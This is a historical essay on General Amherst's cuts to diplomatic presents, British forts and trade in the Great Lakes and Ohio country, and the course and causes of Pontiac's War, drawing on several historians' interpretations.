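Amherst wrote to Johnson on 22 February 1761 that once traders had set up at the British posts, Native people could buy everything they needed with furs, so the Crown had no need to give them presents. Officers could still hand out small tokens. In June he told Johnson that he did not intend "ever to Attempt to gain the Friendship of the Indians by presents". In August he complained that the more Native people got, the more they asked for.

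He objected to presents partly because he considered them bribes and partly because he thought they made people idle. He believed that a man who could beg provisions at a fort would never hunt for his family. General Robert Monckton, his subordinate in the provinces south of New York, told Croghan in April 1761 that Britain would relieve unavoidable need but would not maintain anyone in idleness. Watson connects this attitude to a common eighteenth-century belief that a people's way of life shaped their character, and that trade could therefore improve it. The policy was also expected to save money, which mattered to a government with a large war debt.

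Watson finds that many British officers also thought of presents as a wartime habit, which the French and British had created by competing for allies. On that view, Britain could stop giving them once the rivalry ended. Lieutenant James Gorrell, who took command of Fort Edward Augustus, a small western post, wrote that Native people "had always been used to large presents from the French". Thomas Hutchins, who toured the posts in 1762, reported that the French had given great presents three or four times a year, in peace as well as war.

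The officers were right that rivalry had made presents larger. They missed the other reasons for giving them, such as covering the dead and paying for the use of land, which remained after the French left. The historian Gregory Evans Dowd argues in *War under Heaven* that the British did know what presents meant to Native people, and wanted to end them partly because they resented having to follow Native forms of diplomacy. Watson disagrees, and the letters he quotes contain far more complaints about French generosity than about Native custom. Still, some officers may have both resented the custom and blamed the French for it.

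Amherst still rewarded some Native men. In May 1761 he issued 182 medals to those who had stayed with his army all the way to Montreal, and told officers to favour anyone who wore one. When he first planned the medals, in September 1760, he had wanted Native people without one kept out of the posts. Unlike the goods a chief shared out, a medal rewarded a man for his own service to the British army, so he owed his chief nothing for it.

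The Indian Department's accounts alone would not show how much Native people lost, because officers at the posts also gave presents. They bought the goods with their own money and sent their accounts to the commander-in-chief, so they risked not being repaid. Amherst ordered checks on accounts that seemed high. In April 1762 he told Bouquet that the department's expenses needed a commanding officer's written order, except in emergencies. Gorrell wrote that his orders made him uneasy because he doubted he could keep so many people in good temper with nothing to give. He disobeyed and gave his visitors powder, lead, blankets and shirts, and his journal records no trouble with them.

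### Trade at the posts

Amherst's plan depended on a fair and plentiful trade, which the British meant to confine to the forts, where officers could watch the traders. But the fur trade was still in disorder after the war. A *Letter* to Johnson from his deputy Daniel Claus, written in Montreal in March 1761, discusses the disruption of the French trade. Watson describes goods as very scarce in the first years of the occupation. Many of the traders who did go west brought poor goods and charged high prices, so even a family with plenty of skins might not be able to buy what it needed.

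Amherst told Johnson in September 1762 that if Native people were industrious, they could trade their skins for gunpowder and would not need it from the Crown. But they needed powder to hunt for those skins, and a family that ran out could recover only by borrowing from a trader or receiving a present. Amherst's policy made presents harder to get.

Amherst also banned the sale of rum to Native people, blaming it for idleness and for violence around the forts. He sometimes talked of weaning drinkers onto weak spruce beer, but nobody seriously tried to supply any. Traders evaded the ban by carrying rum around the posts and selling it in the villages. At Toronto they did so much business that Native people reached British posts with no clothes, having sold everything they owned for drink. Soldiers who went there to stop the trade brought back only one trader and one trader's servant.

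Better trade would have eased these hardships, but it could not have renewed alliances as presents did. Amherst made matters worse by cutting presents while the trade he expected to replace them was still failing.

### The forts

British troops also stayed where many Native people had expected them to leave. The Ohio nations had made peace in 1758 on the understanding that the army would go once it had driven out the French. After the surrender of Canada, Oneidas and Tuscaroras reminded Johnson of British wartime promises. In May 1763 an Onondaga leader complained to him about Fort Brewerton and the post at Oswego Falls. He said the general had told his people that the posts were temporary and would protect provisions, but every day they saw people there clearing large fields of Onondaga land.

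The British government wanted the forts so that troops in the west could guard against a French return and restrain the worst conduct of settlers and traders. The forts could also serve as places for trade and councils. Johnson had urged the government to build forts. In 1756 he reported that Senecas, Onondagas, Tuscaroras and Oneidas wanted them in their countries, and the next year he recommended a line of forts to deter attacks after a French defeat. The nations were willing to accept forts on some terms, and had allowed French posts in return for trade and presents. Britain kept the posts but cut the presents.

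Fort Pitt worried the Ohio nations most. The British had built it beside the ruins of Fort Duquesne, and its garrison grew to more than a thousand men. By April 1761 traders and other civilians had more than 160 houses outside its walls. Native leaders wondered whether the British meant to build another Philadelphia there. At Niagara, Amherst allowed officers and former officers to settle land near the fort so that they could supply the garrison cheaply. The Genesee Senecas were especially angry about British building at the portage, where travellers carried boats and goods around the falls.

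The British also built new posts. On 12 August 1761 Bouquet ordered Lieutenant Elias Meyer to take thirty privates and a few junior officers to Sandusky Bay, on the south shore of Lake Erie, and build a small blockhouse with a palisade. *The Location of British Fort Sandusky* (Beattie, 1950) reprints the order, which gives the purpose as a "halting place" for parties travelling to and from Detroit. The blockhouse therefore mainly served the army's convenience, and it stood near Wyandot towns. According to *Inland Seas* (1950), a journal of Great Lakes history, the Wyandots disliked the idea from the start, and many of the traders based there were accused of unfair dealing.

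In the usual local story, a Wyandot (Huron) leader named Nicolas gave English traders permission to build on Sandusky Bay in 1745. Beattie doubts that they built on the same site and thinks the fort in the story may have been only a palisaded village. If Nicolas did give permission, Wyandots had once invited the English to the bay as an alternative to the French. By 1761 a British colonel had less need of an invitation to send soldiers there.

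The forts were much weaker than their number suggested. The army had fourteen posts and outposts spread over about 100,000 square miles. Most were flimsy timber buildings, and many of the smaller ones held only ten to twenty-five men. In 1761 soldiers at Fort Le Boeuf, south of Lake Erie, fought with a party of Native men who were stealing the garrison's horses. The soldiers retreated inside, and the men fired on the fort. When the shooting stopped, the commander invited them in, gave them a drink, told them not to steal horses, and let them go. Bouquet sent twelve men and a corporal to reinforce him, but the garrison was still too small to insist on punishment safely.

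### Johnson's council at Detroit

In July 1761 Johnson set out for Detroit to meet the nations of the lakes and investigate the rumours of war. The Canajoharie Mohawks who opposed the journey may have feared that Britain would deal with those nations directly, without the Six Nations as intermediaries. Captain Campbell had sent Johnson a record of a council at the Wyandot town near Detroit, where the Six Nations failed to win over the western nations. Amherst was pleased, and took the record as evidence that the western nations would stay loyal to the king.

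SNAC's *Minutes of the several conferences held by Sir William Johnson*, an entry in an online guide to archives, lists trade rules, land disputes and conflicts with settlers among the subjects of Johnson's councils that year. Mohawks, Oneidas and Odawas were among those represented. Native representatives complained repeatedly about the conduct of British officers and soldiers. On 16 September, at the end of his stay, Johnson sent instructions to the western posts, telling officers to stay on good terms with their Native visitors, keep soldiers away from them and use French inhabitants as interpreters. He warned Gorrell not to go west unless he would do his best to please the people there.

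Johnson also gave presents, in quantities that surprised Amherst. According to SNAC's summary of Amherst's *Letter to Sir William Johnson, 1761 December 26*, Amherst congratulated Johnson on a successful council but wanted him to rely more on friendly trade and less on bribery. He also wanted the posts closed to Kayashota, a Seneca messenger, because he considered the Senecas treacherous. Yet he enclosed two warrants to pay Johnson's accounts. So ten months after Amherst's February letter, Johnson, as head of the Indian Department, could still give large presents at a major council and be reimbursed.

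This may have made the later cuts harder to accept, because people who had received generous presents from the king's own representative in September had reason to expect more from the officers he left behind. Gorrell faced these expectations within weeks. Johnson had promised to send him wampum, but none came, so Gorrell borrowed beads from Native women and other officers to make six belts, one for each nation he expected. He then found that some nations needed a belt for each town.

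### Warnings from agents and officers

Johnson told Amherst that the shortages and cuts were making Native people resentful, and Croghan sent similar reports from Fort Pitt. In March 1763 Croghan described the people passing through as "uneasy" at getting no powder. He also pressed Captain Simeon Ecuyer, who commanded the fort that winter, for 45 pounds of powder and 90 pounds of lead, along with knives and vermilion paint. In January Ecuyer complained that he feared he was already doing too much for Native visitors. In April he told Bouquet that he would receive the Shawnees coldly, and two weeks later that they had left "very much dissatisfied".

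Amherst thought that agents such as Johnson and Croghan exaggerated the danger to make themselves important. The suspicion was reasonable, since their influence did depend on having presents to give. But Johnson also gave warnings that gained him no presents to distribute. In March 1762 he wrote to the governor of Connecticut about colonists who planned to settle the Wyoming Valley, on the Susquehanna, where the Six Nations disputed their claim. Lincoln (1907), in *A Calendar of the Manuscripts of Sir William Johnson*, quotes his prediction that bloodshed and an emptied frontier "must inevitably follow".

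Army officers, many of whom had no stake in the Indian Department, provided stronger support for the agents. Campbell and his successor at Detroit, Major Henry Gladwin, told Amherst that they could not manage without some presents. Watson points out that officers who wanted their expenses repaid had a reason to call them necessary, so their letters are not neutral evidence either. But several risked their money and careers by continuing to give presents, which suggests that they believed what they wrote. Years later, Johnson observed that army officers tended to change their minds about these expenses once they had served at an outpost.

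Some garrisons also relied on Native people for food. In November 1762 Gladwin told Amherst that Ouiatanon, a post in the Wea country, depended almost entirely on Native hunters for meat, and that its commander might have had to abandon it without them. Earlier that year Ensign Holmes, at the Miami post, had complained to Bouquet that Native hunters brought in too little meat and constantly asked him for presents. With the French gone, Britain no longer feared losing these people to a rival, but it still needed their help. Amherst, in New York, gave that need much less weight than the men at the posts did.

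In June 1762 Campbell suggested a yearly allowance for presents, and Bouquet proposed something similar in January 1763. Bouquet said the British used to give powder, lead and knives to warriors setting out against nations to the south. Since this had stopped, he said, warriors had been stealing horses and cattle, disrupting trade and discouraging farmers from bringing food to the forts. He argued that a small fixed sum each year would prevent this. Watson thinks Bouquet stressed these problems because he knew Amherst was not afraid of war. Amherst called such presents bribes and refused, but he allowed Bouquet to help people who were in need because of age or infirmity.

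### Effects in the villages

Hunting suffered first. Watson writes that most Native hunters had lost the skill to hunt with bows many years earlier, so a family without powder and shot risked starvation. It also had no skins to trade for more powder, or for the cloth and tools it had once received partly as presents. The shortage was worse in some villages than in others. People near Detroit could get some powder from Campbell, and those who visited Gorrell also received some, but travellers at Fort Pitt in the autumn of 1762 were turned away. Anyone who could reach a French trader in the Illinois country had another possible source.

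The cuts also weakened village leaders. When an officer sent a chief home empty-handed, the chief had nothing to share and lost standing as well as comfort. Chiefs who had advised friendship with Britain lost the most, because they could no longer point to any benefit from it. Amherst thought he was discouraging beggars, but he also weakened the people most likely to argue for peace. By early 1762 a Native man who gave Gladwin information at Detroit was so afraid of discovery that he refused to speak through an interpreter. He asked the soldiers to throw him out as a troublemaker whenever other Native people saw him in the fort.

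Disease added to the hardship, although Amherst's cuts did not cause it. Typhus, dysentery and smallpox were common in the garrisons, and at Niagara disease killed 149 men, including the commander, in 1759 and 1760. Watson cites research by Matthew Ward on how permanent garrisons repeatedly infected their Native neighbours. A hunter who fell sick could not feed his family or gather skins to sell. People then needed the food that officers had given them during the war even more, but Amherst's general rule was to treat a request for it as a sign of laziness. He made an exception for the infirm and left officers to decide who deserved help.

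### Treatment as a conquered people

Many Native people concluded that the British saw them as conquered. The cut in powder alone could suggest this, because an empire that kept its neighbours short of ammunition might be preparing to attack them. In April 1762, Walters warned Johnson that if the British gave nothing at all, people would easily believe "We Intend them Some hurt". The forts, the cleared fields and the missing presents supported the same conclusion.

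Amherst also claimed the right to punish Native people under British military law. He ordered officers to confine and try anyone who caused trouble at a post, just as they would a soldier. The rule applied even to Mohawks, who had fought for Britain. When some of them took twenty-six pigs from Ticonderoga, he told the commander to lock up anyone guilty of such crimes until he could arrange a trial. To a nation that had never accepted British rule, a British court-martial was a claim to authority over it. Amherst may have thought equal treatment fair, and he did send those who attacked Native people to the same kind of justice as those who attacked soldiers.

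The garrisons' everyday treatment of Native people did further damage. At Fort Ontario the commander refused to let Native visitors make long speeches, the usual form of their diplomacy. When people at Canajoharie asked for an empty blockhouse to use as a school, soldiers turned it into a stable. Soldiers robbed and beat Native visitors at Niagara, and men of the garrison at Venango murdered five. Some people at Oswegatchie, on the St Lawrence, moved across the river to get away from the British, and Amherst was glad to see them go.

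Watson warns against treating this as the policy of the whole army. One soldier received 100 lashes for killing a Native man's horse, and officers had four others whipped for robbing a Seneca. In October 1761 Bouquet ordered his men to arrest colonists who hunted or settled on Native land and send them to Fort Pitt for trial, though he had his own interest in land speculation there. These measures gave Native people some protection, but they left the forts in place and did not restore the presents. On 20 April 1763 Gladwin reported from Detroit that the Six Nations, Shawnees and Delawares were ill disposed towards the British. They said the British had taken so many posts in their country to make slaves of them.

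## Pontiac's War

On 27 April 1763, a week after Gladwin sent that report, about 460 warriors met on the Ecorse River, roughly ten miles south-west of his fort. Pontiac, a war chief of the Detroit Odawas, had called the council to persuade them to attack. Fighting began early in May, and by the end of June Native forces had captured eight British posts and attacked Detroit and Fort Pitt. Most of the fighting was over by the autumn of 1764, and Pontiac made a formal peace in July 1766.

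The nations that fought in 1763 did so without the support of an empire. In earlier wars Onontio, the French governor, had called the warriors together and supplied their powder. Now their own leaders had to do both, and also persuade villages that had often been enemies to take the same risk at about the same time.

### The war belts

An earlier attempt to unite the nations against the British had failed. In 1761 two Seneca leaders, Tahaiadoris and Guyasuta (the Kayashota whom Amherst wanted shut out of the posts), sent war belts to the lakes and the Ohio country, asking the nations there to help drive the British out. The Senecas of the Ohio country, or Mingos, feared the ring of British forts around them. In June people at Detroit told Captain Campbell about the plan.

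Their reasons are uncertain, but a village that went to war risked facing the whole British army alone, and it could expect thanks and perhaps gunpowder if it informed instead. British promises of plentiful trade were also still recent in 1761. Johnson's council at Detroit that September kept the peace for a while, but belts continued to circulate.

According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's entry on Pontiac, Odawa, Ojibwe, Wyandot and Potawatomi chiefs met secretly at Detroit in the summer of 1762, along with others from Lake Superior and two French Canadians. They probably met to discuss war, though this is not certain. In November Alexander McKee, one of Johnson's agents, reported that Delawares were sending belts to the Senecas, Shawnees, Odawas, Ojibwes and Potawatomis. Conn (2020), in *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America*, quotes a warning that Croghan sent to Bouquet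 the next month. The Delawares said they had never intended war, but thought it "full time to prepare to Defend themselves". They believed that Britain was not selling them powder for hunting because it meant to attack them, and that it had cut presents in revenge for the last war.

Early in 1763 the Senecas tried again. They sent a war message to the Wyandots, who did nothing. Another belt travelled through the Delawares and Shawnees to the Miamis, where Ensign Holmes intercepted it. British officers had been hearing of such plans for almost two years, and because no attack had come, they probably found the next warning easier to dismiss.

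News that France had ceded the country arrived at about the same time. It gave people less reason to wait for the French to return, but not everyone believed it, and a rumour that France would recapture Quebec also encouraged people to fight. Some warriors may therefore have fought because they thought the French were gone for good, and others because they expected them to return.

### Neolin's teaching and Pontiac's councils

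Neolin, a Delaware prophet, began preaching in the Ohio country in 1761 or 1762. He taught that the Master of Life had created all Indians as brothers, separately from Europeans and Africans, and that they had lost land and power through their own corruption. He told them to give up alcohol and polygamy, purge themselves with an emetic, gradually trade less with Europeans, and in time learn to hunt with bows and arrows again.

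Neolin's teaching helped a coalition in two ways. It gave Odawas, Delawares and Senecas, who had no common council or language, a reason to think of themselves as one people. It also offered an answer to Amherst's control of powder, since people who could live without guns would not need it. But living without guns was still a distant prospect. On the evening of 27 May, a party of Native people camped near Fort Pitt with horseloads of furs, and the next morning they sold the furs to the traders for bullets, hatchets and gunpowder.

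Pontiac told the story of Neolin's vision to his allies. The main source is an anonymous French journal, probably by a Detroit notary named Robert Navarre. According to American Journeys, an online collection of historical documents, the manuscript is said to have been found when workmen demolished an old house in Detroit. It disappeared after its publication in 1854 and was found again in 1905 on the floor of an abandoned house. The speeches in it are a Frenchman's versions of what Pontiac said, and modern readers usually read them in translation.

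In the *Journal of Pontiac's Conspiracy*, excerpted by Empire and American Religion (2026), the Master of Life asks Native people why they let whites live on their lands and reminds them that they once needed no gun or powder. He makes an exception for the French, whom he loves and supplies, and orders war only against "those dogs clothed in red". Neolin seems to have wanted a wider separation from Europeans. Pontiac may have changed the message because he hoped for French help, or the French author may have softened it.

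At a second council, Pontiac complained that English goods cost twice as much as French ones and wore out sooner, and that the English gave no credit when hunters left for their winter camps. He said the English commander had laughed when told that some of Pontiac's people had died, whereas a Frenchman would have mourned with him. The commander had also refused to help the sick. All but the last of these complaints compared the British directly with the French, and all concerned duties that a father owed his children. Pontiac also said that the English were few and that his listeners could defeat them.

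### The forts that fell

He was right about the numbers. Amherst had about 8,000 troops in North America, but only about 500 were in the region where the war broke out. He had also sent men from the continent to attack Havana. Gladwin held Detroit with fewer than 150 British soldiers, according to a short biography of Pontiac from the Supreme Court of Ohio.

On 7 May Pontiac entered Detroit with about 300 men, who had hidden weapons under their clothes. An informer had warned Gladwin, and the whole garrison stood armed around the visitors. Pontiac left without giving the signal to attack, but began a siege two days later. On 10 May he offered to discuss a truce, then held the two officers who came out to meet him. One of them, Campbell, who had kept giving out gunpowder at Detroit when Amherst wanted him to stop, died in captivity.

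Over the next six weeks eight smaller posts fell. Sources disagree about some of the dates, and the table gives the alternatives.

| Post | Date in 1763 | Attackers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandusky | 16 May | Wyandots | They entered for a council, killed 15 soldiers and several traders, and burned the post |
| St Joseph | 25 or 26 May | Potawatomis | They used the same trick and killed most of the 15 soldiers |
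| Miami | 26 or 27 May | Miamis | They lured Ensign Holmes outside and shot him; his nine men surrendered |
| Ouiatanon | 1 June | Weas, Kickapoos, Mascoutens | They captured about 20 men and killed nobody |
| Michilimackinac | 2 or 4 June | Ojibwes | They chased a ball through the open gate during a game and killed about 15 of the 35 men, then 5 more later |
| Venango | about 16 June | Senecas | They killed the whole garrison of about 12 and its commander |
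| Le Boeuf | about 18 June | Probably Senecas | Most of the 12 or so soldiers escaped to Fort Pitt |
| Presque Isle | 21 or 22 June | Odawas, Ojibwes, Wyandots, Senecas | The 30 to 60 men surrendered on a promise of safe passage; the attackers took them captive and killed many |

Some accounts count nine lost forts, perhaps because they include Fort Edward Augustus, which Lieutenant Gorrell abandoned after Michilimackinac fell. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography names Miamis and Illinois, instead of Potawatomis, as the captors of St Joseph.

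The eight garrisons together had fewer than 200 men, so their loss did not weaken the British army much, but it showed how far the posts had depended on their neighbours' consent. Most of the first five fell to people whom the soldiers let in or went out to meet, because the garrisons needed Native hunters and customers and could not keep their gates shut. A year before the war, the Wyandots had warned the commander at Sandusky that they would burn the blockhouse down. At Venango, the Senecas made the commander write down their grievances before they killed him.

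How soldiers had treated Native people may have affected what happened to the soldiers in the war. The Weas and their allies had been on good terms with the garrison at Ouiatanon and apologised for taking the fort, saying that other nations had obliged them to. Gorrell, who had disobeyed orders by giving presents, left his post without losing it to an attack. But Campbell's generosity did not save him, and both Ouiatanon and Fort Edward Augustus were far from the centre of the war.

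### Detroit and Fort Pitt

The attackers failed to take the posts that had stronger defences and some means of supply. Roughly 870 to 900 warriors eventually joined the siege of Detroit. They could stop small parties on the lake, and in late May they surprised Lieutenant Abraham Cuyler's convoy at Point Pelee, which was carrying 96 men and 139 barrels of provisions. But two armed ships, the *Huron* and the *Michigan*, continued to supply the fort into September.

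Storming the walls might still have worked, but many attackers would have died. The besiegers came from small bands that could not spare even a few warriors, and no leader had the authority to order such an assault. Pontiac also had to feed his force. His men took food from French farmers near the fort, and late in May a dozen of the farmers came to him to complain. He promised to stop the looting, but in return he asked them to supply provisions and to let Native women plant corn in their fields.

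The alliance around Detroit began to break up after a few weeks. Some Odawas tortured and killed prisoners during a drinking bout, which angered the Potawatomis. The son of a respected Ojibwe chief accused Pontiac of breaking the rules of war. Potawatomis told Gladwin that the Odawas had forced them to fight, and on 6 July they left the alliance, followed by one group of Wyandots. The Potawatomis had reason to exaggerate the pressure to a British officer, but there had been some. Pontiac had threatened another group of Wyandots, who wanted to stay neutral, until they gave him 60 warriors.

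Captain James Dalyell reached Detroit in late July with about 260 British reinforcements. Against Gladwin's advice, he led 247 men out at night to surprise Pontiac's camp. French Canadians had warned the besiegers, who killed Dalyell and many of his soldiers near a creek later called Bloody Run. Pontiac won the battle but was no nearer to taking the fort. In October most of his Odawa and Ojibwe followers left for their winter hunting grounds. The men who fought also had to hunt for their families, so they could not maintain a siege all year.

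Fort Pitt was a harder target still, with brick-faced ramparts, sixteen cannon and about 230 soldiers and militiamen. News from Detroit, some of it false, spread the war there. Parkman writes in *History of the Conspiracy of Pontiac* that Shingas, one of the Delaware leaders who had asked for peace in 1758, woke a trader named Calhoun on the night of 27 May and begged him to leave. Shingas said that the Odawas and Ojibwes had captured Detroit and every other fort in the interior. Detroit had not fallen, and the British still held most of the other posts. If the Delawares believed this report, they thought they were joining the winning side.

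Nearly 550 people crowded into Fort Pitt, including more than 200 women and children. Delaware leaders repeatedly tried to talk the garrison into leaving before they seriously tried to force it out. On 24 June Turtleheart, a Delaware, told the officers that theirs was the last British fort in his people's country. On 26 July he reminded Captain Ecuyer how often the Delawares had asked the army to go, and said the land was "ours, and not yours". Ecuyer refused to leave. The Delawares, Shawnees and their allies attacked for several days, then left on 1 August to stop Colonel Bouquet, who was marching to relieve the fort with about 500 men. They met him on 5 August near Bushy Run, about 26 miles to the east. Bouquet lost many men but drove them off, and he reached Fort Pitt later that month.

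British soldiers were still not safe between their forts after Bushy Run. On 14 September at least 300 Senecas, Odawas and Ojibwes ambushed a supply train at Devil's Hole, on the Niagara portage, where British building had angered the Genesee Senecas. They then defeated two British companies that came to help. More than 70 soldiers and wagon drivers died, making it the deadliest action of the war for the British.

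In the bargaining example's terms, Amherst had underestimated *H*, the harm that Native nations could do, and he was slow to revise his view. On 7 July he learned that three more forts had fallen. Two days later he conceded in a letter to Johnson that the Six Nations could have cut British communications at any time since the troops left for Havana. But he still thought that Britain would lose only some "Inferior Posts & a few of our People at first", and that such an attack would end in the nations' "Total Extirpation". He was now relying on *c*, what they would lose in a war, to deter them. The Genesee Senecas, who belonged to the Six Nations, had already joined the fighting.

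### Smallpox at Fort Pitt

Smallpox had broken out inside Fort Pitt before the talks of 24 June. When Turtleheart and another Delaware, Mamaltee, asked for provisions to take home, the officers gave them food and liquor, along with two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. William Trent, who commanded the fort's militia, wrote in his journal that he hoped this would "have the desired effect". His trading firm later billed the army for replacing items taken "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". Ecuyer approved the bill, and General Thomas Gage, Amherst's successor, eventually did too.

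ExplorePAHistory's *Pontiac's Rebellion* explains that Ecuyer and Trent acted without orders from Amherst or Bouquet, who were discussing a similar scheme by letter. In July Amherst asked whether they could send smallpox among the hostile nations. Bouquet answered that he would try to spread it with blankets, and Amherst approved, but there is no evidence that Bouquet carried out the plan.

These documents show what the officers intended, and Daily Maverick's *Weaponised smallpox* (2026) treats the episode as the only well-documented case of its kind in colonial history. Historians disagree about whether the attempt worked. Fenn (2000) finds circumstantial evidence that it did. Others point out that smallpox was already spreading among Native people that spring. Gershom Hicks, a former captive, said about a hundred Delawares, Shawnees and others died of smallpox between spring 1763 and April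 1764.

Ranlet (2000), in *The British, the Indians, and Smallpox*, calls for evidence instead of assumptions and notes that Turtleheart and Mamaltee were both well a month later. In an article by the journalist Kiger, he adds that Trent would have boasted in his journal if the plan had succeeded. The delegates' health is better evidence than Trent's silence, because Trent could not reliably know who fell ill in the villages. Even so, the delegates may have been immune and passed the blankets on to people who were not. Nobody can now prove that the gift caused any deaths, or rule it out. The gift did not end the siege quickly, since the attackers kept up their campaign against the fort for five more weeks.

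### Appeals to France

Throughout the war Native leaders tried to bring France back. A French army would have helped them against the forts, and a lasting French presence would have restored the alternative to Britain they had lost in 1760. Later historians have found no official French part in the war, though British officials suspected that the French had started it. Gregory Evans Dowd concludes that Native leaders sought French intervention, "not the other way around".

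Pontiac flew a French flag in his village and claimed that Detroit's former French commandant had sent him a war belt. On 18 May he made the French settlers write to Captain Neyon de Villiers, who still commanded Fort de Chartres in the Illinois country, and ask for help. The settlers added that they were "forced to submit to what the Indians demand of us". A messenger returned on 25 July and reported that Neyon would send no troops. Cuyler had meanwhile brought the text of the Treaty of Paris to Detroit, where anyone could now hear its terms. Perhaps 300 young French men joined Pontiac, while other settlers formed a company to help defend the fort.

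On 29 October another messenger from Fort de Chartres confirmed the peace between France and Britain and brought letters from Neyon urging the nations to stop fighting. Two days later Pontiac wrote to Gladwin that he accepted the word "my father has sent to make peace". He was stopping because his French father had asked him to, and he did not mention defeat or British authority. He then set out for the Illinois country to try to change Neyon's mind in person.

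Charlot Kaské, a Shawnee war chief, took the appeal farther, travelling down the Mississippi to New Orleans to ask French officials for help. For a time he had more influence in the Illinois country than Pontiac, but he found no French official willing to renew the war. After Pontiac made peace, Kaské crossed the Mississippi rather than accept British sovereignty.

These appeals failed partly because the French government did not want another war. It had just given up Canada to end the last one, and had promised Louisiana to Spain. A commandant in the Illinois country who attacked the British would have broken a treaty his king had signed. French officers instead tried to help the British take over. According to the French historian Villiers, the British nonetheless needed almost three years after the peace to occupy the Illinois country.

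The French in Louisiana also had little to give. Villiers describes a colony with no more than a thousand soldiers, almost always empty storehouses, and often mouldy Spanish gunpowder. He may have exaggerated the shortages, since he was praising the governor, Kerlérec, for holding on with so little. But even a willing governor would have struggled to replace the trade and presents that had once come through Montreal. The French at Fort de Chartres could give Native leaders letters, news and perhaps some private trade, but they could not make those leaders' threats to change sides credible.

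### The campaigns of 1764

The British government recalled Amherst in August 1763, and the Board of Trade, which advised it on the colonies, blamed him for the war. Gage kept most of Amherst's plan for punishing the nations, but allowed Johnson to make peace with those who were willing, at a council at Niagara in the summer of 1764. Gage then sent two expeditions west.

Colonel John Bradstreet set out along Lake Erie in August with about 1,200 soldiers and a large party of Native allies. He doubted that he could win by force, so when bad weather stopped him at Presque Isle, he made peace with a delegation of Ohio leaders under Guyasuta. He also promised to halt the second expedition. He had no authority to do either, and Gage rejected the treaty.

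At Detroit, Bradstreet chopped up a peace belt from Pontiac to discredit him, which shocked the people at the council. He also claimed that they had accepted British sovereignty, but Johnson doubted that anyone had properly explained this to them. Bradstreet's army could reoccupy forts, but he needed the nations' agreement to change their status, and he knew too little about their diplomacy to get it.

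Bouquet left Fort Pitt on 3 October with 1,150 men and marched to the Muskingum River, close to many Delaware and Shawnee towns. The Ohio nations were now isolated, because the peace talks at Niagara and Detroit had removed most of their allies. Johnson had also persuaded the Six Nations to send a war party against them. Bouquet demanded all their captives, including people whom Native families had adopted during the last war. The Ohio leaders reluctantly gave up more than 200 and left hostages for the rest. British diplomacy contributed as much to this result as Bouquet's soldiers did, by dividing the nations that had fought together in 1763.

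Gage could not repeat this in the Illinois country because it was too far away for his army. In 1765 he decided to occupy it by negotiation and sent Pontiac a wampum belt. Kickapoos and Mascoutens attacked Croghan on his way there, but he still met Pontiac and arranged talks. Pontiac made peace with Johnson in 1766 without giving up any land, prisoners or hostages.

### The dead and displaced

About 400 British soldiers died in the fighting, and Native captors may have tortured another 50 to death. Estimates of colonists' deaths vary much more. One puts the civilian dead at about 450. Croghan thought 2,000 settlers had been killed or captured, and some later writers turned this into 2,000 killed. Dowd dismisses Croghan's figure as a "wild guess", since Croghan was in London when he made it. About 4,000 people fled their homes in Pennsylvania and Virginia.

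The British kept no good count of Native losses. At least 200 warriors died in battle, and the number of other Native people killed is unknown. About 3,500 warriors fought some 3,000 British soldiers, and on these rough figures the warriors suffered lighter losses. But small villages could not replace their dead as easily as Britain, which could send more men across the Atlantic.

Both sides killed civilians. In July 1764 four Delaware warriors killed a schoolmaster and ten children in Pennsylvania. The colony brought back its scalp bounties, which covered women and children over ten. The previous December a group of colonists, the Paxton Boys, had murdered twenty Susquehannocks who lived peacefully near Lancaster, fourteen of whom were in official custody for their protection. The governor offered rewards for the ringleaders, but nobody arrested them. This failure gave Native people little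 reason to trust British promises to control settlers.

### Explanations of the war

In 1851 Parkman described the war as a single conspiracy, masterminded by Pontiac, in which the nations planned to destroy the garrisons and then attack the settlements. Most later historians reject this account. Francis Jennings described Pontiac as only a local war chief in a resistance that involved many nations.

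The dates support the sceptics, because the attacks spread outwards from Detroit and most of the Ohio nations joined almost a month after the siege began. Pontiac also sent belts to distant Ojibwes and Odawas but attacked without waiting for their answers, which he is unlikely to have done if he was coordinating a general rising. He only ever directly commanded the force around Detroit.

Richard Middleton's *Pontiac's War* (2007) restores some of Pontiac's importance. Middleton credits Guyasuta and Tahaiadoris with the idea of freeing all the country west of the mountains, but argues that Pontiac had adopted it by February 1763 and built the coalition by sending belts to one nation after another. Middleton may overstate his case in places, since Conn cites research by Jon Parmenter suggesting that the belts Pontiac displayed in April came from the Delawares.

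Many leaders had wanted a war since 1761, but none had managed to start one. Pontiac made the first large attack, and villages that joined after him no longer risked fighting alone. His emissaries also persuaded the Weas and their neighbours to attack a garrison they liked. So he was probably essential to the timing and spread of the war, even though he did not plan or command most of it.

Historians also disagree about what the nations were fighting over. Dowd stresses the nations' status and the army's behaviour. He argues that most of those who fought faced no immediate threat from settlers, and that British officers' contempt made them fear a kind of slavery. Richard White puts more weight on the alliance. In his view, the British had replaced the French as the "father" in the alliance but refused to act as a father should.

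Dowd's and White's explanations overlap a good deal, and both fit Pontiac's complaints about prices, credit and a commander who laughed at the dead. If Dowd is right, the nations mainly wanted the British to stop treating them as subjects. White's account implies that many would have accepted a British father who behaved as the French one had. Pontiac's speech partly supports each view, because he missed French generosity but also wanted to block the roads so the English could never return.

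Conn gives land a larger role. He treats the conflict as a Delaware war as much as Pontiac's, and describes settlers pouring into western Pennsylvania along Forbes's military road. He adds that a Connecticut company had begun settling the Wyoming Valley, which Johnson had warned against, and that the Delaware leader Teedyuscung went to Philadelphia to protest in late 1762. Teedyuscung died in a suspicious fire the following April, and more settlers moved in within weeks.

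Parkman wrote that British settlement in 1763 did not reach beyond the Alleghenies. He overlooked the farms and houses around Fort Pitt, but most of the Ohio country still had few colonists. Many Delawares feared that the forts and roads would bring more.

Conn also argues that the price of furs and hides collapsed after a glut in Britain, just when hunters had lost the chance to sell to the French. The Hudson's Bay Company's accounts show beaver prices rising in these years, so any fall must have been limited to other regions, perhaps including the Ohio country, or to other skins.

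Anger over land explains the war much better on the Ohio than on the Great Lakes. At Fort Pitt in July 1763, the Delawares told Ecuyer that the British had cheated them out of their country and that they would fight until they burned Philadelphia. The people who joined Pontiac lived hundreds of miles from the nearest large British settlement and had more immediate reason to resent the officers at Detroit.

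## The return of presents and councils after the war

Britain returned to presents and councils gradually, beginning with a change of commander. Amherst sailed from New York in November 1763 expecting thanks for the conquest of Canada, but ministers wanted him to explain Pontiac's War. George Croghan went to London that winter to lobby for an Indian Department independent of the army, and Johnson made the same case by letter. Amherst's successor, General Gage, let Johnson open peace talks.

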